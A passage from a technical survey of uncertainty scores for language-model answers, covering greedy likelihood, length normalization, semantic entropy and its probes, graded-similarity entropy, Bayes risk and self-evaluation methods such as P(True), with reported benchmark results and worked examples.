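Finding the most likely string would mean searching an enormous number of candidates, so Aichberger and colleagues use the greedy answer instead, which can be a different string. Suppose a model starts with token A (probability 0.6) or token B (0.4), and that A has four equally likely continuations while B has only one. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a string with probability 0.15, but the string that starts with B has probability 0.40.

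Greedy decoding usually found the most likely string in simulations that used artificial distributions, vocabularies of 20 or 100 tokens, and sequences of two to four tokens. In the one setting where it fell short, a search that kept two candidates at each step was enough. Estimates of string entropy from a few samples varied widely in the same simulations. Real answers are far longer, so the TriviaQA experiment by Aichberger and colleagues is a stronger test. They scored each question by the likelihood of one answer. The likelihood of a greedy answer predicted errors much better than that of a randomly sampled one, and a wider search improved the predictions only slightly.

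The derivation explains why the unnormalized probability is a natural quantity. It is the probability that a sample matches the model's most likely string, whereas the per-token mean isn't the probability of any particular event. But the derivation compares that string with another sample from the same model, not with the true answer. The full derivation also includes a term for uncertainty about the model's parameters, which reflects gaps in the training data, but Aichberger and colleagues omit it because it is hard to estimate. The remaining term can be small for a misconception that the model has learned well, and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, likelihood can rank answers worse than chance.

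G-NLL also treats each wording of an answer as a different outcome. In the earlier example with four wordings of "Canberra", the most likely string has a probability of 0.30, so the expected zero-one loss is 0.70. The most likely meaning has a probability of 0.90, so the expected loss over meanings is only 0.10. Aichberger and colleagues also describe this version, but it requires several samples and so loses G-NLL's computational advantage.

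### How G-NLL performed

The experiments used six models from 2024: Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Falcon Mamba with 7 billion, each in a pre-trained and an instruction-tuned version. The questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (elementary arithmetic problems), and each model answered once in a short phrase and once in a full sentence. The competing scores were string entropy and semantic entropy in several variants, each based on ten samples, with a sampling temperature tuned on separate questions.

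G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721 across all settings. The best competitor, at 0.707, was discrete semantic entropy, which groups the samples by meaning and uses only the share of samples in each group. At 80% coverage, the accepted answers were 72.9% correct on average with G-NLL and 72.0% with the best competitor. The differences are small, but G-NLL uses a single answer instead of ten additional samples.

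G-NLL came first in 13 of 18 combinations of model, answer style and correctness function. Its five losses included all three combinations with the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter model. That model is the closest of the six to a deployed assistant, so the overall result may overstate how well G-NLL works in practice.

Short-phrase answers were labeled correct or incorrect in two ways. The first used the F1 score from the SQuAD reading benchmark, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and counted scores above 0.5 as correct. The second used Llama-3.1-70B as a judge, which was the only method used for full-sentence answers. The table averages the reported AUROCs over the six models.

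| Answer style | Correctness function | G-NLL | Length-normalized G-NLL | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrase | Word overlap | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Short phrase | Judging model | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Full sentence | Judging model | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Switching from word overlap to the judge lowers every AUROC on the short phrases by about 0.10, far more than the gap between any two of these scores. Word overlap can also mark a correct answer wrong for being wordy. If the reference is "Canberra", the reply "It is Canberra" has an F1 score of exactly 0.5 and fails. Such labels favor any score that also penalizes extra words, as the sum does. The ranking of the methods is still similar under the judge, though G-NLL leads by less.

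The comparison with the normalized version is more informative. G-NLL had a higher AUROC in all 18 combinations, by about 0.01 on short phrases and 0.07 on full sentences. Aichberger and colleagues explain that most tokens have a high probability, so averaging weakens the influence of the few unlikely ones that carry information about errors. This effect appears only when answers are compared, since dividing by n leaves each token's share of a single answer's total unchanged. An answer that surrounds a doubtful name with many predictable words gets a lower average, and so looks more certain, than one that surrounds it with few. Full sentences have more room for such padding than short phrases, which fits the larger gap. Even so, an AUROC of 0.62 is weak, and uncertainty about wording in full sentences is a likely reason.

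### Quantiles in model cascades

Gupta and colleagues studied a decision closely related to abstention. In a model cascade, a small model answers first, and the system passes the question to a larger model if the small model's score is too low. They compared the sum, the mean and several quantiles on 17 datasets, using FLAN-T5 Base and FLAN-T5 Large.

They plotted the quality of the cascade's answers against the share of questions passed on, and measured the area under the curve. The table gives the percentage change in that area compared with passing questions on at random, for five of the datasets. The task in MNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and TyDiQA contains questions in several languages.

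| Dataset | Sum | Mean | Minimum | 0.4 quantile | 0.8 quantile | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | −2.6 | −0.3 | −2.0 | +5.1 | +7.3 | +10.4 |
| TriviaQA | −13.1 | +3.6 | −13.1 | +4.8 | +2.4 | +15.5 |
| TyDiQA, Swahili | +9.7 | −5.2 | +7.1 | −9.0 | −9.7 | +5.2 |
| Translation, German to French | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +1.5 | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| Translation, French to English | +2.8 | −1.0 | +2.8 | −1.0 | +2.2 | +3.0 |

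No fixed quantile works well on every task. The 0.8 quantile is the best single score on MNLI and the worst on the Swahili questions. In the French-to-English translations, low scores at different quantiles corresponded to different faults. Outputs with repetitions or unknown characters had the lowest minimum scores because they contain a few very unlikely tokens. A low 0.8 quantile, which means that even the fairly predictable tokens had low probability, occurred mostly in short translations.

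Because of this variation, Gupta and colleagues trained a small neural network on the quantiles, the sum and the mean to predict when passing a question on would help. The learned rule needs labeled examples from each task. It was the most consistent method, although the plain sum beat it on the Swahili questions. Giving the network the raw list of token probabilities, padded to a fixed length, worked poorly in many cases.

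These results apply only partly to abstention. Passing a question to the large model helps only when it succeeds where the small one fails. On TriviaQA, the area under the curve was below 0.11 for every method, so both models were wrong on most questions. The sum may have performed worse than chance there because the questions with the lowest scores were too hard for either model, in which case abstaining on them would have been correct.

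### Weighting tokens by relevance

The minimum fails on "hails from" because an unusual verb can lower it just as an uncertain name can. One remedy is to give more weight to tokens that matter for the meaning. The claim score of Fadeeva and colleagues does this in a simple way, by treating function words as completely certain.

Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, compute a weight for every token. Their method, SAR, deletes one token from the answer and uses a separate language model to measure how similar the question and answer are in meaning before and after the deletion. The similarity g lies between 0 and 1, and the token's relevance is 1 − g. After dividing the relevances by their total, so that they add up to 1, the score is

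TokenSAR = −Σₜ rₜ · log pₜ,

where rₜ is the relevance of token t. If all tokens were equally relevant, rₜ would be 1/n and the score would be the negative mean log probability. TokenSAR is thus a weighted form of length normalization. It requires one similarity comparison per token, or 20 for a 20-token answer.

Suppose that, in the three invented answers, the doubtful name has 60% of the total relevance in its answer and "hails" has 2% in its own. The weighted mean is then 0.5^0.6 ≈ 0.66 for the wrong answer and 0.2^0.02 ≈ 0.97 for the answer with the unusual verb. The evenly phrased answer stays at 0.90 whatever the weights. Unlike any of the simple scores, the weighted mean ranks both correct answers above the wrong one.

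The measured gains were much smaller than this example suggests. Duan and colleagues tested four 2023 chat models with 13 to 33 billion parameters on TriviaQA and SciQ's science questions. They drew five samples per question and counted an answer as correct if its Rouge-L score, another measure of word overlap, reached 0.5. The average AUROCs were as follows.

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| String entropy, not normalized | 0.675 |
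| String entropy, length-normalized | 0.644 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.653 |
| TokenSAR | 0.678 |
| SentSAR | 0.727 |
| SAR (both combined) | 0.724 |

TokenSAR, which weights tokens by relevance, has an average AUROC 0.034 higher than that of normalized entropy. But normalization had lowered the AUROC by 0.031 on these questions, so most of this gain only offsets that loss. TokenSAR beats unnormalized entropy by just 0.003 on average, and by at most 0.010 in any of the eight combinations of model and dataset.

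Most of the gain from SAR came from its other component, SentSAR, which doesn't weight tokens. SentSAR raises the probability of each sampled answer according to how similar and how probable the other samples are, so an answer that agrees with the rest counts as less uncertain. Adding token weights to SentSAR changed the average from 0.727 to 0.724. The evidence supports comparing whole answers more than it supports weighting their tokens.

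MARS (Bakman et al., 2024) also weights token probabilities by how much each token contributes to the meaning. Aichberger and colleagues discuss SAR and MARS but didn't test them, so their results don't show whether relevance weighting improves on G-NLL. A direct test would have to apply the weights to the greedy answer and use a correctness function other than word overlap, because Duan and colleagues' labels have the same weakness as the F1 scores.

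### When normalization helps and when it harms

Whether to normalize depends largely on what counts as wrong for the task. If each token has some independent chance of introducing an error, and a single error makes the whole answer wrong, then the chance of a correct answer is a product over tokens. Longer answers are therefore more likely to be wrong, and dividing by length would remove useful information. If the label instead grades the overall quality of a text, and length depends mainly on the input, a long output is no worse than a short one, and the unnormalized sum wrongly penalizes it.

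Mathematics is close to the first situation. Vashurin and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K fell as solutions got longer. They evaluated the sum and the mean by the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ordering and 1 for a perfect one. With Llama 3.1 8B, the sum scored 0.32 and the mean 0.30. With Gemma 2 9B, the sum scored 0.30 and the mean 0.25. *TokUR* (2025) also reports that normalization lowered the AUROC of the log-likelihood on GSM8K, MATH500 and DeepScaleR.

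Much of the sum's advantage in mathematics may come from length alone. In *TokUR*, a score based only on token count, with shorter solutions treated as more confident, was competitive on all three sets. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found the same for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500. A threshold that relies on this effect could fail if a new prompt made the model write longer solutions to the same problems.

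In translation, output length depends on the source sentence, and Vashurin and colleagues found little relation between length and quality. Their results still depended on which of three automatic graders they used to measure quality. The mean beat the sum in all 24 combinations of model and dataset with MetricX, but in only 14 with COMET and 13 with XCOMET. The sum did worst on translations from Finnish, where its ratio under XCOMET was between −0.03 and 0.04, no better than a random order. The mean scored between 0.37 and 0.49 on the same translations.

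The French-to-English cascade is a counterexample, since the sum was useful there and the mean was worse than chance. The small model's longest translations tended to contain repeated phrases, so length did indicate poor quality. The type of task therefore isn't enough to decide whether to normalize for length, because models differ in how they fail.

In the G-NLL experiments, greedy likelihood worked better without length normalization on factual questions, especially when the answers were full sentences. The answer is usually one name or number, and averaging over the surrounding words reduces its effect on the score. For string entropy estimated from ten samples, however, normalization raised the average AUROC from 0.677 to 0.689 in the same experiments. One long, unlikely sample can dominate an average of summed log-probabilities, and normalizing limits its influence. Duan and colleagues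 found that normalization made string entropy worse with older models, so it doesn't reliably help or hurt sampled scores.

There is less evidence on longer texts. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) tests a score computed partly from sequence probabilities, for models that process images as well as text. Normalizing these probabilities by length made small, inconsistent differences on short answers, but the normalized version did best of all methods on long-form generation. Because the score has other components, this is only indirect evidence about likelihood alone.

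Another way to correct for length is to subtract its estimated effect from the score. Vashurin and colleagues fit the line û = α · n + β to the uncertainty scores of a set of outputs, where n is the output's length, then subtract û from each new score. When the score is a sum over tokens, each token then contributes −log pₜ minus a typical amount α, so a long answer gets a high uncertainty score only if its tokens are less likely than usual. The correction needs no labels when quality is unrelated to length. When quality does vary with length, a second line fitted to labeled examples adds back the part of the trend that reflects quality.

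On translations from Finnish by Llama 3.1 8B, graded by COMET, the correction raised the sum's ratio from 0.19 to 0.47. On GSM8K, it raised the mean's ratio from 0.30 to 0.38 for Llama and from 0.25 to 0.36 for Gemma, but left the sum's almost unchanged. The mean did better than the sum once the relation between length and accuracy was built in. This suggests that the mean's length bias had hidden useful information about errors in mathematics.

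The sum, the mean and the minimum all use the same token probabilities, so once a few hundred answers are labeled, a developer can test all three with almost no extra work. The developer should also check whether the error rate changes with length, and compare the scores among answers of similar length. If a score predicts errors across the full range of lengths but not among answers of similar length, it may be measuring little more than length.

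## Semantic entropy over sampled answers

A low score computed from one answer's token probabilities may reflect either doubt about a fact or a choice between wordings. Semantic entropy avoids this ambiguity by comparing the meanings of several answers to the same question. Kuhn and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues changed the calculation and tested it on full-sentence answers.

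### The algorithm

For a question x, the system takes four steps:

1. Sample several answers from the model. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten at temperature 1, with top-p sampling at 0.9 and only the 50 most likely tokens at each step.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that whenever either is true, the other must be true as well.
3. Assign each group c a probability P(c | x).
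4. Compute the entropy over the groups, −Σ P(c | x) · ln P(c | x).

The system generates the answer it returns in a separate run at a temperature of 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. The score therefore describes the question and doesn't depend on that answer.

The entailment check in step 2 needs a second model, which takes the question as input along with the answers. "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only when read as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" Farquhar and colleagues tried DeBERTa-large, a small model trained to recognize entailment, and general-purpose language models prompted to do the same. For full sentences they chose GPT-3.5, whose judgments agreed well with those of human raters.

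The grouping algorithm takes the answers one at a time, compares each with only the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. This shortcut assumes that sameness of meaning is transitive, so if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Ten answers require nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ. Each comparison involves up to two entailment checks, one in each direction.

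### Counting samples or adding probabilities

The discrete version of semantic entropy sets P(c | x) to the share of samples in group c. It needs only the text of the answers, so it works with commercial services that return no token probabilities.

The other version adds up the sequence probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to 1. The model in the earlier example gives Canberra a total probability of 0.90 across four wordings, and Sydney 0.10. If all five strings appear among the samples and each distinct string is counted once, the groups get exactly 0.90 and 0.10, however often each string was sampled. The discrete version gets these values only if the samples split 9 to 1.

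Raw probabilities can also show how much of the distribution the samples missed. If the samples contain only the four Canberra wordings, their probabilities add up to 0.90, so the other 10% lies in strings outside the sample. Rescaling discards this information. The check is practical only for short answers, because a handful of long sentences covers a tiny part of the distribution.

Farquhar and colleagues use length-normalized probabilities instead of raw ones, though they note that this has little theoretical justification. Normalization makes the groups' weights more equal. If a model replies "Canberra" with probability 0.9 or "Sydney" with probability 0.1, and each reply has two tokens, the normalized values are the square roots, 0.95 and 0.32. Rescaled to sum to 1, they become 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.56 nats.

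With longer answers, the result depends on whether the system counts a repeated string once or every time it is sampled. If both replies are eight-token sentences, their normalized probabilities are 0.99 and 0.75. Adding each distinct sentence once gives Canberra 57% and Sydney 43%. If nine of ten samples say Canberra and one says Sydney, adding all ten gives 92% and 8%, close to the simple count. Normalized probabilities vary so little between long answers that adding every sample gives nearly the same result as the discrete calculation, which may explain why the two versions perform alike.

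The 2023 version instead averaged −log P(c | x) over the samples. OATML, the Oxford research group behind the method, reports in its blog post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that weighting each term by its probability gives much better results. The group also found bugs in its earlier code that had made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been.

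Semantic entropy performs almost as well when it is estimated by counting samples (the discrete version) as when it uses the samples' probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found similar performance for both versions. Li and Du (2026) compared them on four open-weight models from 2024 in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. Averaged over four sets of questions, the discrete version's AUROC was lower for every model, but by less than 0.01.

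### What ten samples can detect

If nine of ten samples mean "Canberra" and one means "Sydney", the discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.33 nats.

If all ten agree, it is −1 · ln 1 = 0.

Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If the model answers Sydney with probability 0.1, the chance that none of the ten samples gives that answer is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The table gives the chance of each outcome.

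| Samples naming Sydney | Chance | Discrete semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.61 |
| 4 or more | 1% | about 0.67 |

The true semantic entropy is 0.33 nats, but the average estimate is 0.27 because the samples often miss rare meanings. Twenty samples would still miss Sydney 12% of the time, and reducing that chance to below 5% takes 29.

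The estimate can also take only certain values. With ten samples, none of these lies between 0 and 0.33 nats, so thresholds of 0.05 and 0.30 both make the system decline any question on which even one sample differs in meaning from the rest. A developer who wants a threshold slightly looser than full agreement needs more samples or a score that takes more values.

Truncated sampling can exclude a rival answer. If the reply begins with the city's name and "Canberra" has a probability of 0.90, top-p sampling at 0.9 will never produce "Sydney", however many samples are drawn. Farquhar and colleagues didn't find their results particularly sensitive to the sampling settings, but this effect matters for a system meant to catch rare disagreements.

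### When the grouping is too strict or too loose

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with answers from Llama 2 Chat 70B. When asked which sector of construction includes refineries and power plants, the model named the industrial sector each time, in differently worded sentences. String entropy flagged this as a likely error because the wording varied, while semantic entropy correctly did not. When asked about the function of the protein STARD10, the model described a different role in each sample, and both scores flagged the question. When asked which country's national music is fado, it gave almost identical answers, and neither score flagged the question.

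The fourth example is a false alarm caused by over-strict grouping. The question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so two-way entailment put them in separate groups. Semantic entropy therefore flagged the returned answer as uncertain, although it was correct. String entropy didn't flag it, since the sentences were nearly the same.

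Grouping can also be too loose. OATML describes a question about which organ encephalitis inflames, where the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer. These are different answers in that context, so merging them hides a real disagreement. OATML therefore recommends checking examples from the intended use before relying on the score.

For short answers about claims in biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a more lenient rule that groups two answers if one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This would fix the BSkyB case, but the relation is no longer transitive. "1998" can be grouped with either "1 October 1998" or "5 March 1998", but those two dates contradict each other. If "1998" comes first, the algorithm puts all three answers in one group and the entropy is 0, but if a full date comes first, the algorithm forms two groups. The score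 therefore depends on the order of the samples, which should not matter.

### The 2024 experiments on full sentences

The main experiments used six chat and instruction-tuned models from 2023: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion. Each model answered 400 questions from each of five datasets, covering trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), biomedicine (BioASQ), Google searches (NQ-Open) and elementary arithmetic (SVAMP). Farquhar and colleagues left out the reference passages supplied with some questions because the models made too few errors when they could read them. The answers were single sentences of about 100 characters, and GPT-4 judged whether they matched the reference answers.

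| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 |

Naive entropy is string entropy with length-normalized probabilities. Embedding regression is a probe that predicts correctness using logistic regression on the model's final hidden state. Semantic entropy's average scores ranged only from 0.78 to 0.81 across model families and sizes, and unlike the probe and P(True), it used no labeled examples. The probe did even worse when it was trained and tested on questions from different datasets.

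The 0.10 gap between semantic and naive entropy is large, but full sentences favor semantic entropy because they can be reworded in more ways. In experiments that mixed short phrases and full sentences, Aichberger and colleagues found an advantage of only about 0.02 for discrete semantic entropy. The 0.790 figure is best read as a result for one group of older models and one style of answer.

### Arbitrary errors and consistent ones

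Semantic entropy is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

Other errors are consistent across samples. A model may have learned a common misconception from its training data, may make the same reasoning mistake every time, or may have learned to give false answers because training rewarded them. The samples then agree, so the entropy is low or zero, and no threshold separates these errors from correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that their method doesn't address these cases.

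The labels in the experiments counted every kind of error, so Farquhar and colleagues regard their AUROC as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. Semantic entropy also beat a correctness probe, which can learn to spot any type of error, and this suggests to them that confabulations are one of the main kinds of error. That argument depends on a strong probe, but theirs had only 400 training examples per dataset and used only the final hidden state, so poor training could also explain its low score. The share of arbitrary errors in 2023 models is also weak evidence of the share in current ones.

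### Cheaper estimates from a probe

OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as a plain answer, including both the samples and the comparisons, and says in its post that about five samples are plenty. Li and Du, however, found improvement beyond five samples. With Llama-3.2 1B, the average AUROC of their own sampling-based score was 0.73 with three samples, 0.77 with five and 0.81 with ten. Using 20 or 50 brought no further gain, even though larger samples are much better at finding rare alternative answers. Answers with a probability of 10% or less apparently add little to the ranking on these questions.

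Once trained, a semantic entropy probe needs no sampled answers. In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024), the probe is a logistic regression on a single hidden state, the vector of activations at one layer and one token. To create the training data, the researchers generate a greedy answer to each question, store the hidden state, draw ten more answers and compute their discrete semantic entropy. They split the questions into high- and low-entropy groups at the threshold that minimizes the squared deviations within each group, and train the probe to predict a question's group.

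This procedure requires no correctness labels, so it works with any collection of questions. The hidden state can come from near the end of the answer or from the last token of the prompt. A probe on the prompt's last token is slightly less accurate, but it gives a score before the model has written anything.

Kossen and colleagues tested probes on Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3 models. On short answers, the probes separated high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. Some of the highest values are misleading because BioASQ contains many yes/no questions. Answers to these have few possible meanings, so a probe for a weak model can score well just by recognizing the question type.

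A further experiment tested whether the probe responds to the model's actual uncertainty. Giving Llama-2-7B the passages that contain the answers to TriviaQA questions raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy also fell, even though its training data included no prompts with passages.

These probes predicted errors about as well as probes trained directly on correctness when the training and test questions came from the same datasets. They did better on unfamiliar datasets, with average AUROC gains of 0.02 to 0.11 depending on the model and answer length. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model and thus easier to read from its activations, whereas a correctness probe may learn which topics in its training set are difficult. Both kinds of probe were less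 accurate than scores based on ten samples.

The training target also limits what the probe can detect. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the question is labeled "low entropy" in the training data, and a perfect probe would reproduce that label. Correctness probes like those of Obeso and colleagues (2025) and Davidov and colleagues (2026) require data labeled for correctness, but they can in principle learn to recognize consistent errors.

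There is little recent evidence on semantic entropy probes. *SEReDeEP* (2025) builds them into a detector for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from retrieved documents. It reports that the probes lose about 10% of precision compared with sampled semantic entropy, but it cites earlier work for that figure, so it doesn't show how large the loss is for newer models.

### Graded similarity in place of groups

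Strict grouping requires a yes-or-no decision about whether answers like "1998" and "1 October 1998" belong together. A graded method instead gives each pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1 and computes an entropy from the matrix of similarities. Li and Du rescale the matrix's eigenvalues λᵢ to sum to 1 and use the Rényi entropy of order 2, −ln Σ λᵢ². When the answers fall into fully separate groups, the eigenvalues equal each group's share of the answers.

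Suppose seven samples give the full BSkyB date and three give only the year. In a simplified version of the method, the entropy is −log Σ λᵢ², where Σ λᵢ² = 0.7² + 0.3² + 2 · 0.7 · 0.3 · s² and s is the similarity between the two forms. If s is 0, as in strict grouping, the entropy is 0.54 nats. If s is 0.9, the entropy falls to 0.08 nats, which removes the false alarm.

The similarity measure must separate answers that differ in detail from answers that contradict each other. Sentence embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a vector, often fail at this because they score related topics as similar, even when the answers conflict, as "Canberra" and "Sydney" do. Li and Du therefore multiply the square root of embedding similarity by the square root of an entailment score. On Llama-3.2 1B, this combination averaged an AUROC of 0.809, compared with 0.804 when entailment dominated and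 0.794 when embeddings did. Their full method also lets each answer belong partly to several groups before it computes the eigenvalues.

The experiments used ten samples per question and averaged results over NQ, CoQA (questions about a given passage), BioASQ and TriviaQA. Kernel language entropy is an earlier graded method that uses the ordinary entropy of the eigenvalues. The degree score is simpler and measures only each answer's total similarity to the others.

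| Model | Semantic entropy | Discrete semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy | Degree score | Li and Du's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.801 | 0.794 | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.809 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.807 | 0.803 | 0.816 | 0.824 | 0.828 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.793 | 0.793 | 0.807 | 0.814 | 0.819 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.800 | 0.796 | 0.816 | 0.815 | 0.821 |

The new method beat semantic entropy by 0.01 to 0.03. But the degree score came within 0.01 of the new method on every model, so most of the gain comes from using graded similarities, not from the more elaborate steps that follow. Li and Du also compared several orders for Llama-3.2 1B on the same four datasets that they used for the main results. With an order close to 1, which corresponds to ordinary entropy, their method averaged 0.796, below plain semantic entropy. Its advantage on that model therefore depends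 on the choice of order 2, which was made using the test questions.

### Expected utility and Bayes risk

An abstaining system needs to estimate how likely its answer is to be wrong, or how wrong it is likely to be. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method from machine translation, estimates this directly. It treats the model's samples as stand-ins for the unknown correct answer and chooses the answer with the lowest average loss against them. *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (2026) defines utility as one minus loss, so the answer with the lowest risk also has the highest expected utility. The system abstains when even the best candidate has a low expected utility.

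Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, work out the risk for several kinds of answer. For a question with one correct answer, the loss is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. The best candidate is then the most common meaning, and the risk is one minus its share of the samples. This is the expected zero-one loss over meanings that Aichberger and colleagues describe, and it can rank questions differently from semantic entropy:

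| Split of ten samples | Semantic entropy (nats) | Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 1 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.23 | 0.4 |

Entropy is higher for the 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 split than for the 5, 5 split because the minority answers are scattered. But if each answer's share matches its true chance of being correct (post-training can prevent this), a system that returns the most common answer is wrong 40% of the time in the first split and 50% of the time in the second. Bayes risk, the expected error rate, ranks the two splits correctly for such a system.

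The minimum risk is also a lower bound on the samples' average loss against the truth, as Tomov and colleagues show, and this guarantee requires no calibration. For example, if ten samples split 4, 3 and 3, at least six must be wrong, because the correct answer can't have a larger share than the most common one. The bound doesn't limit how high the loss can be, since ten identical wrong answers have a risk of zero.

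Bayes risk is most useful when answers can be partly right. Suppose half the samples for "Which oceans border the USA?" list only the Pacific and half list the Pacific and the Atlantic. The semantic entropy is 0.69 nats, the same as if half listed only the Pacific and half only the Indian Ocean. If the loss counts wrong and missing items, the risk is 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second. The list that minimizes this risk contains every item that appears in at least half of the samples. If the samples each name one of three oceans, and each ocean appears in a third of them, this list is empty and the system abstains.

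Tomov and colleagues tested the approach with 20 samples from each of four 2025 models, two Gemma 3 and two Qwen3. They ranked the scores by how well each predicted answer quality. Bayes risk came first on lists, summaries, translations and questions that call for a probability distribution, but was only competitive with existing scores on TriviaQA's single-answer questions. Choosing items by majority also improved the lists. For Gemma 3 4B, the number of wrong or missing items per question fell from 0.93 with greedy decoding to 0.73.

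For translation, where almost every sample differs a little from the others, *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (Daheim, Meister and colleagues, 2025) used expected utility to decide which sentences to leave untranslated. The experiments used small models trained from scratch on German-to-English data and measured utility by word overlap. The average utility over all pairs of samples was a slightly better score than the utility of the chosen translation alone. For a single model, the score required random sampling. It failed completely with candidates from beam search, which keeps the most probable strings and so produces near-duplicates.

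Pooling samples from several separately trained models improved the score further. These models don't necessarily make the same mistakes, so their disagreement could expose some errors that a single model makes consistently, though Daheim and colleagues didn't test this separately. The comparisons take a lot of computation. Four models with 20 samples each require 6,400 utility calculations if the system compares every sample with every other, or 1,600 if it compares samples only within each model and adds up the results.

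## Asking the model whether its answer is correct

Semantic entropy and Bayes risk measure uncertainty by comparing many sampled answers. A system can also ask the model directly whether a finished answer is correct or, before it generates one, whether it can answer the question. This takes much less compute than drawing ten samples, because the reply is one token or one number.

### Three ways to ask

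P(True) comes from the first token of the model's reply when the system asks whether a proposed answer is true or false. As with multiple-choice letters, several tokens can stand for each reply, so Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, adds up the probabilities for each reply and rescales the two totals:

P(True) = p("True" tokens) / (p("True" tokens) + p("False" tokens)).

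If the "True" tokens have a total probability of 0.60 and the "False" tokens 0.20, P(True) is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. The formula excludes the remaining 0.20, which belongs to other tokens.

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) also includes a version that samples the reply several times and uses the share of "True" replies as the score. This version works without token probabilities, but ten replies allow only eleven different scores.

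P(IK), the probability that "I know", applies to a question instead of an answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, the researchers added a small output layer to the model and trained it to predict P(IK) from the last token of the question. The training target is the share of answers sampled at temperature 1 that are correct, so if 12 of 40 samples are right, the target is 0.3. P(IK) can therefore be low even when the one answer the system returns is correct.

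P(IK), a model's predicted probability that it knows the answer to a question, rose when the prompt contained a document with the answer or a useful hint for a mathematics problem. A predictor like this might learn only which questions are hard for models in general. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* tested this by comparing two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each model predicted its own successes better than the other's, but the advantage was modest, so much of P(IK) may still reflect general difficulty.

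The third method is to have the model state its confidence as a number in ordinary text. A prompt in *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) includes the model's earlier answer and asks only for a confidence between 0 and 1, with up to two decimal places. Other prompts ask for the answer and the confidence together, which avoids a second query. Because the system reads the number from the text, this method works with any service.

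### One token that judges a whole answer

Papers often call P(True) a "token-level" score, so it can be confused with token entropy. Both come from the distribution over a single next token. Token entropy measures uncertainty about how the text continues, whereas P(True) scores a complete answer, because the token it uses is the model's reply when asked whether that answer is correct.

In the earlier example, the model has four ways to word the answer "Canberra". Its most likely string has a probability of 0.30, and its first token has an entropy of 1.51 nats, mostly because it can word the answer in several ways. If the model's judgments agreed with its own answer probabilities, it would give "Canberra" a P(True) of 0.90, the total probability of that meaning. The choice of wording no longer matters because the prompt already contains the answer.

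The entropy of the true/false token would be the wrong score here. P(True) values of 0.95 and 0.05 both give an entropy of 0.29 bits, although the first indicates a correct answer and the second an incorrect one.

### What a second look can add

In a perfectly consistent model, P(True) for the most common meaning would equal that meaning's share of a very large set of samples, which is one minus the Bayes risk. P(True) would then take less computation than sampling but add no information. It can do better than sampling only if the model uses knowledge when checking the answer that it did not use when writing it.

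There are good reasons to expect this in some cases. A model writes from left to right and usually continues a wrong opening instead of correcting it, but when it checks an answer, it processes the whole answer at once. Some answers are also easier to check than to find. For example, you can check that 3 solves x² − 5x + 6 = 0 by calculating 9 − 15 + 6 = 0, without knowing a method for solving the equation. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* reports that self-evaluation improved with size across models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, and interprets this as a sign that checking improves faster than answering.

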